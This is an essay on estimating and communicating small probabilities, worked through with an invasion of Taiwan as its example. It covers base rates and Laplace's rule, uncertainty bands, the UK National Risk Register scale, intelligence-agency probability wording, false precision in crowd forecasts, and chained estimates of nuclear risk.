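Suppose one analyst gives each crisis of a certain type a 1% chance of ending in war, and another gives it 3%. None of 100 independent crises ends in war. The probability of this result is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, if the first analyst is right, and 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8%, if the second is. The result therefore favours 1% over 3% by only about 8 to 1. A single war among the 100 crises would have reduced that to 2.5 to 1.

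Smaller probabilities are even harder to tell apart. The same 100 quiet cases favour 0.1% over 1% by only 2.5 to 1, and reaching 20 to 1 would take about 330 quiet cases.

In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about nuclear war, pandemics, AI and other threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the 172 questions to reach an outcome. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Accuracy also had no clear relation to how much risk people saw by 2100, so the results can't yet show whose long-range estimates deserve more trust.

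An unlikely event is much more informative when it happens than when it doesn't. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and specialists 8.6%. The result favours the specialists' figure by 3.7 to 1. About twenty other events with the same pair of forecasts would have to not happen to cancel that out.

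Researchers can also wait longer before scoring forecasts. Tetlock and Karvetski (2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about two things that seldom change, national borders and which countries have nuclear weapons, over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on borders. An invasion of Taiwan depends on both military capability and territory, so it is hard to say which result applies.

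Some critics of forecasting tournaments, including the risk analyst Nassim Taleb, put warnings of systemic disasters first, even if that means many false alarms. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), a reply from the tournament side, concedes that nobody knows how far the methods behind superforecasting improve judgements of rare, high-impact events. It adds that the critics need such judgements too, because they can't say how many false alarms are worth tolerating without at least a tacit estimate of the probability. This second point is sound, since a government that refuses to estimate the risk of a war still has to decide how much to spend on preparing for one.

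### Building a band for an invasion of Taiwan

A forecaster can start from the base rate. China has not invaded the main island of Taiwan in the roughly 75 years since the Nationalist government retreated there in 1949. The simplest estimate, zero wars in 75 years, would make an invasion impossible. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by starting from the assumption that every yearly rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After *s* events in *n* years, the estimate for the next year is

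(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2),

which here is 1/77, or 1.3%.

That figure depends partly on the starting assumption, which amounts to adding one imaginary year with an invasion and one without to the record. A common alternative adds half of each and gives 0.7%, and Taiwan's history, however long, cannot establish which assumption is right.

The record does provide an upper limit. At a constant rate of 3.9% a year, there would be only a 5% chance of 75 years without an invasion, so 3.9% is the 95% upper bound. (Dividing 3 by the number of quiet years gives nearly the same answer, 4%.) The record provides no corresponding lower bound, because a rate of zero fits it perfectly. Since the upper bound is three times the estimate, a forecaster might reasonably set the lower end at a third of the estimate, which makes the first band 0.4–3.9%.

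The answer changes if the question covers Taiwan's smaller islands. China shelled Kinmen in 1954, captured the Yijiangshan islands in January 1955, and began a much heavier bombardment of Kinmen in August 1958. It kept shelling Kinmen on alternate days until 1979, though by the end mostly with propaganda leaflets.

| What counts as an event | Events in 75 years | Laplace's estimate for next year |
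|---|---|---|
| Invasion of the main island | 0 | 1.3% |
| A new crisis with fighting over the smaller islands | 2 | 3.9% |
| A year in which China shelled Kinmen | More than 20 | More than 27% |

A 27% chance of China shelling Kinmen next year is implausibly high. A forecaster who counts only the 47 years from 1979 to 2025, when there was no shelling, gets 2.0%. The choice of what to count, and from when, can therefore matter far more than the choice of formula.

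Kinmen also shows why the years are not independent. Shelling in one year made shelling in the next almost certain, and peaceful years have also tended to follow one another. Both crises of the 1950s began in the first nine of the 75 years. If each had been equally likely to start in any year, the chance of that would have been 1.4%. This isn't a strict test, because one can always find some pattern in two events, but it fits what historians would expect. China was still fighting the end of its civil war, and the United States had left it unclear whether it would defend islands such as Kinmen.

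For decades afterwards, peace held each year for the same few reasons. China lacked the ships to land an army on the main island, and the US Navy stood in the way. Seventy-five years without an invasion are therefore closer to a handful of independent tests than to seventy-five. If only the last ten years resemble the present, Laplace's rule gives 8.3% a year, with an upper bound of 26%. Those numbers depend mostly on the starting assumption, because ten years without an invasion provide little evidence about the probability of a rare event.

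It is probably better to keep the long record and adjust for what has changed. For probabilities this small, the forecaster can simply multiply. Suppose she is estimating the risk for 2027. (The two adjustments are illustrative, and another forecaster could defend different ones.)

1. China's navy is far stronger than it was for most of the period. She doubles the estimate, and thinks this adjustment could be wrong by a factor of two either way.
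2. The US officials who spoke to Reuters in October 2026 thought purges had delayed China's preparations and that Beijing would wait for Taiwan's 2028 election. She divides by three, again give or take a factor of two.

The result is 1.3% × 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.9%.

The base rate could be off by a factor of three, and each of the two adjustments by a factor of two. If all three errors were at their worst in the same direction, her estimate would be off by a factor of 12, and the band would be 0.07–10%. Independent errors partly cancel, so she combines them by taking the logarithm of each factor, adding the squares and taking the square root: √(1.10² + 0.69² + 0.69²) = 1.47, which is the logarithm of 4.4. Dividing and multiplying her estimate by 4.4 gives a band of 0.2–3.8%. The difference between 0.9% and 1% is negligible with this much uncertainty, so she can report "about 1%, within a band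 of 0.2–4%".

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's crowd gave the equivalent of 2% a year for a wider event that included blockades and missile strikes. That is compatible with 1% for an invasion alone. The 8.2% a year implied by the Metaculus forecasts of July 2025 is well outside the band, but those forecasts came before the later purges. Market prices for unlikely events are little help, because traders' interest costs can be as large as the probability.

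She should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If she lowers her estimate because of the purges, and again because officials call an invasion unlikely, she has counted the purges twice, since they are one of the officials' main reasons. Her errors would also no longer be independent, so the band should be wider.

### Asking in percent or in odds

Even a careful forecaster's number may depend on how the question is asked. In a survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates, recruited online, for the probability, in percent, that humanity would be extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5%. The researchers later showed the same people about ten events with known probabilities and asked them to answer by completing the phrase "a 1-in-X chance". The events ranged from a coin landing tails, through death by lightning (1 in 300,000),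 to a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median answer fell to about 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

Neither answer is a good estimate. On a percentage scale, many people don't think of giving a number much below 1%. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI causing human extinction and put the chance at about 15%. The second method was biased too. When the researchers removed the least likely examples from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list.

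The survey also changed the format and the examples at the same time, so it can't show which of them affected the answers. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* suggested separating the two by giving one group the rare events in percentages and another group common events as "1 in X". That test would be cheap to run, and it ought to come before anyone blames percentages alone.

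It is unknown whether experts are as easily swayed. By September 2024 the institute had not tried the second method on specialists or superforecasters. In the same discussion, one of its employees expected a smaller effect, because specialists had mostly formed their views beforehand and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. A critic replied that even an effect a thousand times smaller on superforecasters would change the estimates enormously. The percentage answers aren't reassuring, because the public's 5% lay between the superforecasters' median of 1% and the specialists' 6%. However, the superforecasters' median was 0.074% for extinction through nuclear war and 0.01% for extinction through engineered pathogens, so they at least weren't treating 1% as the bottom of the scale.

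Psychologists have long known that people handle small probabilities badly. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) describes two opposite errors: people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but they give it too much weight when someone asks them to think about it. A forecaster who has spent a month reading about Taiwan is more likely to make the second error.

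Ordinary noise has a similar effect. If the true chance is 1% and people's answers scatter by several points, an answer can be several points too high but at most one point too low. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites research on this end-of-scale effect and notes that the tendency to avoid extreme probabilities can persist when researchers average many people's forecasts. A large crowd's mean forecast for a rare event may therefore be too high even if no individual is biased.

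Comparisons with familiar events might help people estimate very small probabilities. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that a given American's death would be from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than 1 in a million. When he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000, so her first guess was too low by a factor of at least 20 and her second by a factor of about 1.4. This was one person answering one question, and Karger said he didn't know whether the method works on average. At the time, an experiment led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov was finding that some ways of asking gave more accurate answers than others, but it had only a few hundred participants.

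Questions about lightning or stings are useful because researchers can look up the answers. Morris also proposes a test in simulated worlds, where researchers set the true probabilities themselves. Good performance there would be encouraging, but forecasters can use statistics to judge the risk of lightning, and nobody has comparable statistics for a war.

A geopolitical forecaster can estimate a small probability by comparing the event with a run of heads in fair coin tosses. Five heads in a row have a 3.1% chance, seven have 0.8% and ten have 0.1%. She can ask whether an invasion of Taiwan in 2027 is more or less likely than seven heads in a row, then try longer or shorter runs. Each extra head halves the probability, so the steps are ratios, as they should be for small probabilities.

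Stan Pinsent, replying to Morris, suggests two other methods. One is to choose the order of magnitude first (for example, 1–10% or 0.1–1%) and then narrow the estimate within it. The other is to show people what their answers imply. If a forecaster gives 0.9% for an invasion and 1% for any invasion, blockade or strike, she is claiming that 90% of the time China's first major use of force would involve a landing, which she may not believe once she sees it.

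The "1 in X" format is less suitable for reporting the result. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may think 1 in 700 is the bigger risk because 700 is the bigger number. It recommends frequencies for chances below 1%, where percentages need decimals, and advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators. The ends of the Taiwan band should therefore share a denominator. "Between 2 and 40 in 1,000" is easier to compare than "between 1 in 500 and 1 in 25". Giving the percentage as well adds only a few words.

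### A national scale made for rare events

For emergency planning, the British government uses a finer scale than its Probability Yardstick, which has a single phrase for everything below about 5%. Its *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July 2026, is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. According to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026), it contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. The register scores the likelihood and impact of each from 1 to 5.

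The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) scores likelihood on five levels, with boundaries at 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%. Each boundary is five times the one before, and three of the levels lie below 5%. The register explains that the top level starts at only 25% because all the risks it assesses are fairly unlikely.

The percentages are chances that the scenario will occur at least once within a set period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards. For malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyberattacks, it is two years, because these can change much faster. Converting both to yearly rates shows how much difference that makes:

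| Score | Chance within the period | Yearly rate, accidents and natural hazards | Yearly rate, malicious risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Above 25% | Above 5.6% | Above 13.4% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1.0–5.6% | 2.5–13.4% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Below 0.04% | Below 0.1% |

A common scale only partly allows the "like-for-like comparison" between risks that the 2025 edition describes. A flood and a cyberattack can both score 3 even when the cyberattack is two and a half times as likely in any given year. Someone planning a budget for the next twelve months should first convert the scores to annual probabilities.

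The two kinds of risk also get their percentages in different ways. For accidents and natural hazards, the 2025 edition describes using data, modelling and expert analysis. For malicious risks, assessors judge the attackers' intent, their capability and the target's vulnerability, then combine the three into one percentage. A forecaster who broke down the risk of an invasion of Taiwan into Beijing's intentions, the PLA's readiness and Taiwan's defences would be using a similar method. In both cases, an error in one part can carry through to the final percentage.

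On this scale, the probability of a deliberate attack on Taiwan would cover two years. A constant 0.9% a year adds up to 1.8%, which scores 3. The band of 0.2–3.8% a year becomes 0.4–7.5% and covers parts of levels 2, 3 and 4. The evidence in this example is therefore too weak to place the risk confidently in one level, even though each level spans a factor of five. A planner who saw only "3" would not know that, so the score needs the band beside it.

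Each likelihood in the register applies to a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the guide defines as the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The 2026 pandemic scenario, for instance, assumes that up to half the population falls ill with symptoms. The government gives this scenario a 5–25% chance within five years and the highest impact score. Milder pandemics could well be more likely, so quoting the percentage without the scenario misstates the chance of a pandemic.

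Leaving out extreme scenarios keeps plans proportionate, but it can also leave out much of the expected harm. Suppose a scenario has a 2% chance and would cost £1 billion, while a far worse version has a 0.1% chance and would cost £50 billion. The expected loss is £20 million from the first and £50 million from the second, so a planner who considers only the first would miss more than two-thirds of the total. Yet existing records can't establish whether the probability of the second is 0.1% or 0.02%.

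## When a precise figure misleads and when a vague one does

A forecast such as "about 1%, within a band of 0.2–4%" helps a planner only if he reads it roughly as the forecaster meant it, and many intelligence officers don't expect readers to do so. Lowenthal warns in his textbook that a numerical probability conveys "a degree of precision that does not exist". The US agencies that wrote a joint estimate in 2007 said they left out numbers because precise ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". In 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose own verbal scheme has 34 expressions to memorise, told its analysts not to use percentages for likelihood.

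Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), treat the charge that numbers create an illusion of rigour as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test. If the charge is right, leaders who see numbers would be more willing to approve risky actions, react more strongly to both good and bad odds, or stop asking for more information.

### Numbers made readers more cautious

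The researchers gave three invented decisions to 208 students at the National War College, most of them senior officers, and to 1,458 people recruited online. The decisions were a hostage rescue in Syria, a drone strike, and help for local forces fighting insurgents. Each had an optimistic, neutral and pessimistic version. Some people, chosen at random, read all the odds in words, and the rest read them as percentages. In the neutral hostage case, it was "likely" (65%) that the hostages were in the compound, and "very likely" (80%) that special forces could bring them out alive if they were there. Readers rated their support for acting and for waiting to learn more on seven-point scales. Another 199 students, at Air University, read only the neutral hostage case.

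| Readers | Decisions | Change in support for acting when the odds were numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Online | All | −0.45 |
| National War College | All | −0.10 (could easily be chance) |
| National War College | Neutral hostage case | −0.92 |
| Air University | Neutral hostage case | −0.81 |

Numbers also made people more willing to wait. At Air University, average support for delay rose from 3.14 to 4.11. None of the three predictions held, and even in the optimistic versions, numbers did not reliably increase support for acting.

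The result for officials is narrower than the result for the online group because it comes almost entirely from the hostage rescue. The War College students' average support for the drone strike and the aid mission changed by less than a tenth of a point. So there is good evidence that giving officials numbers doesn't make them more willing to support action, but weaker evidence that it generally makes them less willing.

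One possible reason for the caution is that readers can multiply 65% by 80% to get a 52% chance that the raid brings the hostages home, which they can't do with "likely" and "very likely". Another is that the numbers may have described a worse raid than the words did. In a later experiment, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (*Verbal probabilities*, 2019) found that readers of intelligence reports took "likely" to mean 73% on average and "unlikely" to mean 29%. In the hostage case, "likely" was converted to 65% and an "unlikely" risk to civilians to 35%. Both conversions make the raid look less attractive, which could explain part of the drop in support.

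### Numbers made some forecasters more overconfident

The second experiment studied people who produce estimates. The War College students and 1,561 people online judged how likely 35 statements were to be true, 30 of them about facts (such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014) and five about the coming months. Some answered in percentages and others with one of seven phrases. To compare the groups fairly, the researchers replaced each phrase with the average of the percentage answers to the same question that fell within that phrase's range. They rounded the percentages in the same way.

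Those who answered in percentages had worse Brier scores, by 14% among the officials and 11% online. Their answers were also more extreme. The officials' percentages averaged 26 points from 50%, while their phrases were equivalent to 19 points. Friedman and colleagues suggest that a person who is nearly sure may start from 100% and come down a little, to 95%. Someone choosing from a list of phrases may instead pick "very likely", which goes down to 80% on the official American scale.

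The size of the gap depends on what the phrases are assumed to mean. If they meant what people usually take them to mean, the gap shrinks to 6% for officials and 4% for the online group. The gap also comes mostly from the weakest forecasters. Without the worst quarter of each group, it falls to 5% and 3%, and among the better half there was no reliable difference.

This fits with the rounding study, in which coarse scales reduced accuracy most for the best forecasters. An agency that can train its analysts and score their forecasts would probably do better to use numbers, but an agency that can do neither has a reasonable case for using words.

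### Exact numbers as a sign of confidence

Even if numbers in general don't make readers reckless, a very exact number might still earn more trust than it deserves. The psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer and his colleagues tested whether people take exactness as a sign of confidence. In their first experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, volunteers judged other people's supposed answers to geography questions. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* reports that they thought a person who answered "2,611 miles" was more confident than one who answered "2,600 miles". In the second experiment, 163 people guessed the prices of goods after hearing suggestions such as $60 or $63. When they then chose advisers for later rounds from the people who had made the suggestions, they preferred those who had given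 more exact figures.

People rely more on fine-grained figures, according to Zhang and Schwarz (2013), but the precision stops mattering once they doubt the speaker's expertise or honesty. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* makes a similar point about forecasts, where an exact probability may make a forecaster seem expert unless the precision seems unwarranted.

A distance or a price has a true value that an expert might know to the last digit, but nobody can know that the chance of a war is 4.17%. A sceptical reader will probably discount the decimals, but they can mislead a reader who already trusts the source, as decision-makers in intelligence agencies and large firms often do.

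Forecasters often round their figures to avoid false precision. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, gives the example of a 12% chance that the United Nations declares a famine in South Sudan. Rounding this to "10%" suggests a guess, but a careful forecaster who believes the chance is exactly 10% would give the same figure, so the reader can't tell the two apart. Lewis would keep the 12% and say separately how firm it is. This is better as long as the reader sees both the number and the statement of how firm it is. When a newspaper or slide is likely to carry only the number, it is safer to round it as well.

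### Words with and without numbers beside them

A forecast can also be so vague that readers supply their own meaning. Wintle and colleagues tested how well the official US scale prevents this. They showed 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian, eight sentences from US intelligence reports. In one, the situation in Afghanistan was "very likely" to get worse. For each sentence, participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the writers meant.

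The main measure was the overlap between a reader's range and the official one, as a share of everything the two covered together. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover, an overlap of 53%.

| How the sentence appeared | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
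|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Words, with a link to the scale | 39% | 64% |
| Words, with the range in a pop-up | 40% | 65% |
| Words, with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Even without numbers, most people's best estimates fell inside the official range. The 32% makes words look worse than that partly because the measure penalises readers who interpret a term more narrowly than the scale does, as Mandel and Irwin (2021) point out in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*. For example, someone who takes "even chance" to mean 45–55% gets an overlap of only 50% with the official range of 40–60%. When Mandel and Irwin rescored the data without this penalty, agreement improved in every format, and the effect of the format stayed the same.

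A scale on a separate page does little good. Only 47% of the people given a link to it clicked, and those who did clicked for about two of the eight sentences, even though the researchers had told them the scale was there. A busy minister is unlikely to check it more often.

Phrases for low probabilities were a particular problem. Of the four phrases that appeared in sentences, "unlikely" had the worst agreement. In a separate part of the study, people who read the phrases without context gave "almost no chance" a higher probability than the official 1–5%. An American analyst would have to use that phrase for a 1% chance of an invasion of Taiwan.

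Mandel and Irwin then tested whether the words add anything to the numbers. They gave 1,202 Americans and Canadians an invented forecast about the survival of 1,000 displaced civilians, using NATO's scale. Some read "likely", some "60%–90%", and some both. Numbers alone produced as much agreement as numbers with words, and both produced more than words alone. Mandel and Irwin cite earlier studies which found that people prefer to give probabilities in words but receive them as numbers, so agencies may keep the phrases because senders prefer them.

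Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put numbers beside its probability phrases from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Its members resisted at first because the figures might look like scientific measurements. According to Alan Barnes, who ran the trial, they got used to the numbers and paid more attention to their own judgements.

### How readers take a range

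*The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts* (Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic, 2010) compared bands with point estimates in three studies. People read mock intelligence forecasts, each with a written account of the evidence and a numerical probability. Readers noticed the extra uncertainty in a band and were not simply put off by it. In one study, they found the band more useful when the probability was higher and the point estimate more useful when it was lower. This is some reason to give a single best estimate for a rare event like a war.

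Bands also seemed to reduce the influence of the written account, which can outweigh a stated number. In *Communicating Risk in Intelligence Forecasts* (Dieckmann, 2007), people read about possible terrorist attacks with stated chances such as 5% or 20%. The description of the evidence affected their sense of the risk more than the stated chance did, especially if they were poor with numbers. A firm that reads two vivid pages about China's landing barges and then "4%" may therefore remember the barges but not the number.

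People who judged the forecasts in hindsight tended to blame the forecaster less, and to find the source more credible, when the forecast had been given as a band. Forecasters therefore have a reason to hedge with one.

Bands also leave room for wishful reading. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) reported two studies in which people's motives and worldviews influenced which values within an ambiguous range they thought more plausible. Skill with numbers did not account for the effect. A factory manager who wants to stay in Taiwan could read 2–8% as "probably 2%", while a colleague who wants to leave reads it as "probably 8%". The effect was weaker when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear, so a forecaster who thinks 4% is the most plausible value should say so.

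Readers also treat the ends of a range as sharp limits. *The boundary effect* (Teigen, Løhre and Hohle, 2018) reports a study in which about 250 people read two geologists' predictions of how far lava would flow. Both geologists thought 30 km most likely, but one gave a range of 25–35 km and the other a range of 5–55 km. Before learning the outcome, 88% of readers thought the geologist with the narrow range was more certain. When told that the lava had flowed 45 or 55 km, readers judged the geologist with the wide range quite correct and the other wrong. It made no difference whether the predictions had mentioned the 30 km.

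In a second experiment, one geologist gave a 50% chance that a flood would reach 4–7 km, and another gave a 90% chance that it would reach 2–9 km. These forecasts are compatible, since the narrower one should miss half the time. Yet when the water stopped at 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, readers rated the wider forecast's correctness at 6.1 out of 7 on average and the narrower one's at 3.2.

These were ranges of distances, which an outcome can fall outside. A war either happens or doesn't, so no single outcome can fall outside a probability band of 2–8%. But readers may well treat 8% as a ceiling in the same way. A firm that should move its production if the chance is above 10% could read "2–8%" as proof that it can stay, even if the forecaster meant only that 8% was the highest figure she had heard from a colleague. "It could be as high as 8%" is probably safer than "at most 8%", because when Teigen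 and colleagues described the upper figure as something that "can" happen, readers accepted outcomes beyond it as consistent with the forecast.

### A crowd forecast of 23.14%

In early 2026, Good Judgment Open displayed a 23.14% chance that Taiwan would accuse China of an unauthorised landing on Pratas before the end of the year. A crowd forecast is an average, so it can have decimals even if no forecaster gave any. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about using crowdsourced forecasting*, from ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory that works on intelligence, gives the example of three people who answer 80%, 65% and 90%. Their average is 78.33%, although each gave a multiple of five.

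The forecast's second digit is doubtful and its decimals are noise. It had fallen by 1.65 points in a week and 4.16 points in a month, though the approaching deadline would cause about half of the monthly fall even without any news. The same question for the previous year, Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will Taiwan publicly accuse the People's Republic* (2024), once stood at 17.40% after rising 2.90 points in a day. The forecast also depends on who happens to take part. If 100 people's answers have a standard deviation of 15 points (an illustrative figure), a different 100 people from the same population would typically give an average about 1.5 points higher or lower.

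Dropping the decimals from a forecast of 23.14% barely affects its accuracy. Even if 23.14% were exactly right, reporting 23% would add two millionths to the expected Brier score, and reporting "about 25%" would make the score only 0.2% worse. Keeping the decimals does harm mainly when someone treats a tiny difference between two forecasts as a real change, for example by writing that the risk of a landing "fell" from 23.14% to 22.90%.

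It is better to round a probability by significant digits than by decimal places, keeping one digit for a small probability like 0.3% and at most two for one like 23%. In late 2023 the RAND Forecasting Initiative reported a crowd forecast of 0.33% for an invasion or blockade of, or attack on, the main island within six months. Rounding that to a whole percentage gives 0%, which would mean the event is impossible. The first decimal is worth keeping because 0.3% is three times 0.1%. The second is too sensitive to individual forecasters to be worth keeping. There were 79 of them, and in a simple average, one changing from 0% to 10% would have raised the result from 0.33% to 0.46%. The forecast is therefore best stated as "about 0.3%", or 3 in 1,000.

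### How a readiness goal became an invasion date

A date can also be falsely precise. In February 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi had told the PLA "to be ready by 2027 to conduct a successful invasion". *Where There Is No Will, There Is No Way* (2026), by the Estonian think tank ICDS, notes that Burns immediately added that this did not mean an attack in 2027. The year is the centenary of the PLA's founding. It was already somewhat familiar in Washington from talk of the "Davidson window", which Fox News traces to a 2021 warning by the top American commander in the region.

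People dropped the qualification as they repeated the date. *Chinese Reluctance to Invade Taiwan and its Policy Implications* (Thompson, 2025) reports that people in American foreign-policy circles often call 2027 the year when China either plans to invade or will be ready to, as though the two were much the same. In *The Chip Insider®–One-China*, a commentary for the semiconductor industry, Hutcheson (2026) reports having predicted that the conflict would start in 2027, and gives Xi's deadline for the PLA to be ready as the reason.

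Suppose there is a 60% chance that the PLA is ready to invade by the start of 2027, and that the chance Beijing invades during the year is 2% if the PLA is ready and 0.3% if it isn't. The probability of an invasion in 2027 is then 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 0.3%, or about 1.3%. Someone who takes "ready" to mean "will invade" would put it at about 60%.

The second term is small but shouldn't be zero, because governments sometimes go to war unprepared. ICDS gives two Chinese examples. Mao sent light infantry against much stronger American forces in Korea in 1950, and fought India in 1962 just after a catastrophic famine. In both cases he saw an immediate threat to China's security. War can therefore come before a readiness date, and reaching that date doesn't mean war will start.

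In March 2026 the US intelligence agencies wrote that China's leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timeline for unification. This contradicts a widespread interpretation of Burns's remark, as Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Intelligence*, but not the remark itself. It is also consistent with the Pentagon's view in late 2025 that China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027, since a government can build the ability to do something without planning to do it. Reuters' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) reports both assessments.

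Some of the coverage then made a smaller error in the other direction. Washington Examiner's *China pursuing nonviolent unification with Taiwan, unlikely to invade in 2027* (2026) changed "do not currently plan" to "unlikely". An invasion is probably unlikely, but the agencies described China's present intentions, and a probability for 2027 must also account for the chance that they change, for instance after a declaration of independence or a deadly collision at sea.

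Liu (2026) argues in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* that countdowns to 2027 influence budgets and military postures, so a wrong date does real harm. As evidence that Beijing is patient, Liu cites the building boom in Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan, which includes a new airport three kilometres from territory that Taiwan controls. That is some evidence about Beijing's plans for the next year or two, though a state can build airports and landing ships at the same time. A wrong date can also mislead companies. One that expects war in 2027 may overpay to leave in a hurry, and one that stays may relax in January 2028, when American officials thought, according to interviews, that the danger might start to grow.

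### Multiplying uncertain estimates

Multiplying rough guesses can produce a figure that looks more exact than any of them. Suppose an exporter thinks there is a 3–12% chance of a blockade next year, and a 50–85% chance that a blockade would stop its shipments for more than a month. Multiplying the low ends gives 1.5%, and multiplying the high ends gives 10.2%. The high end of the result is 6.8 times the low end, compared with 4 times and 1.7 times for the two original ranges. If the exporter multiplies only the midpoints, 7.5% and 67.5%, it gets 5.0625%, which doesn't show how wide the range is.

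The full range of 1.5–10.2% assumes that both guesses are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the method used earlier for the invasion band gives 1.9–8.2%, a range whose ends differ by a factor of 4.4. But errors in such chains of estimates are often related. An exporter who overestimates Beijing's resolve will overestimate both the chance of a blockade and how long it would last. Without a reason to think the errors are independent, it is better to report the wider range.

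In *Formosa*, McGuire and Ottinger estimate the risk of a nuclear war over Taiwan. They start from a crowd forecast of a 37% chance that China invades within ten years, then multiply it by a 50% chance that the United States intervenes and a 5% chance that the war then becomes nuclear, which gives 0.9%. They say where the numbers come from and mention rival figures, so readers can see how much the answer depends on the choice. The nuclear risks they cite range from about 1% for a conflict between India and Pakistan to 6.7% for events like the Cuban missile crisis.

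| Inputs | Invasion | US intervention | Nuclear war | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 37% | 50% | 5% | 0.9% |
| The crowd's figures for the first two steps | 37% | 62% | 5% | 1.1% |
| McGuire's own figures | 25% | 50% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Lowest figures cited | 25% | 50% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Highest figures cited | 37% | 62% | 6.7% | 1.5% |

The published calculation combines the crowd's figure for an invasion with McGuire's own figure for American intervention. Mixing the two sources barely changes the result, but the result depends heavily on the guess about nuclear escalation. Before rounding, the highest product is about 12 times the lowest.

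The uncertainty carries over into any calculation that uses the estimate. McGuire and Ottinger compare their 0.9% with other forecasters' 4–8% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, and conclude that Taiwan accounts for 12–23% of that risk. With the lowest and highest products, the share could be anywhere from 2% to 38%. That range is too wide to support the 12–23% figure, but their case for doing more to prevent a war may well still hold, since even a 0.1% chance of a nuclear war is large.

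A chain can also mislead if its probabilities don't assume that the earlier steps have happened. The chance that the United States intervenes after an invasion could be very different from the chance that it intervenes in some crisis over Taiwan. Another mistake is to treat the product of one chain as the total risk. A nuclear war could also begin with a blockade and no invasion, so the total risk is higher than the product. Adding steps makes the underestimate worse, because each one lowers the product even if the war could happen without that step.

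### A sentence that gives the reader enough

To be complete, a forecast should state the outcome, its likelihood and a timeframe, according to the Swedish Institute of International Affairs. A reader who has to act also needs to know how far the estimate could be off, what it rests on, and what would change it. Here is a sentence that fails on nearly every count:

> "Experts warn that China could move against Taiwan by 2027, and our model puts the risk of conflict at 4.17%."

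The sentence doesn't define "move against" or "by 2027", and "could" is true of anything with a probability above zero. It also doesn't describe the model, and the decimals in its figure make the forecast look more reliable than any forecast of a war can be.

For an invasion in 2027, the estimate worked out earlier was about 1%, with a band of 0.2–4%. A forecaster could report it like this:

> "We put the chance that Chinese forces land on the main island of Taiwan in 2027 at about 1%, though other reasonable assumptions give figures from 0.2% to 4%. We started from some 75 years without an invasion, raised the figure for China's stronger navy, and lowered it for the recent purges and Taiwan's coming election. We would go above 4% if China began gathering landing ships and calling up reservists."

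The sentence is long, and a forecaster could split it into three without losing anything. Including the best estimate with the band makes it harder for readers to pick whichever end suits them. The grounds are brief and include reasons on both sides, because a page of detail about the Chinese navy would make the risk seem higher whatever the stated probability. The last clause describes what a firm should watch for.

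An analyst whose agency requires the official American phrases can write "almost no chance (about 1%)", putting the number in the sentence rather than in an appendix. If there is room for only a few words, "about a 1% chance that China invades Taiwan's main island in 2027" gives the event, the time frame and a number that readers can weigh against the cost of acting.

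## Choosing between a contingency plan and avoidance

A firm with a factory in Taiwan can respond to the risk of a conflict with a contingency plan, such as keeping spare stock in another country, or with avoidance, by moving the factory. A contingency plan limits the damage while the factory stays where it is. It usually costs less than moving, but moving usually saves more if the conflict comes, so the choice depends on how likely the conflict is.

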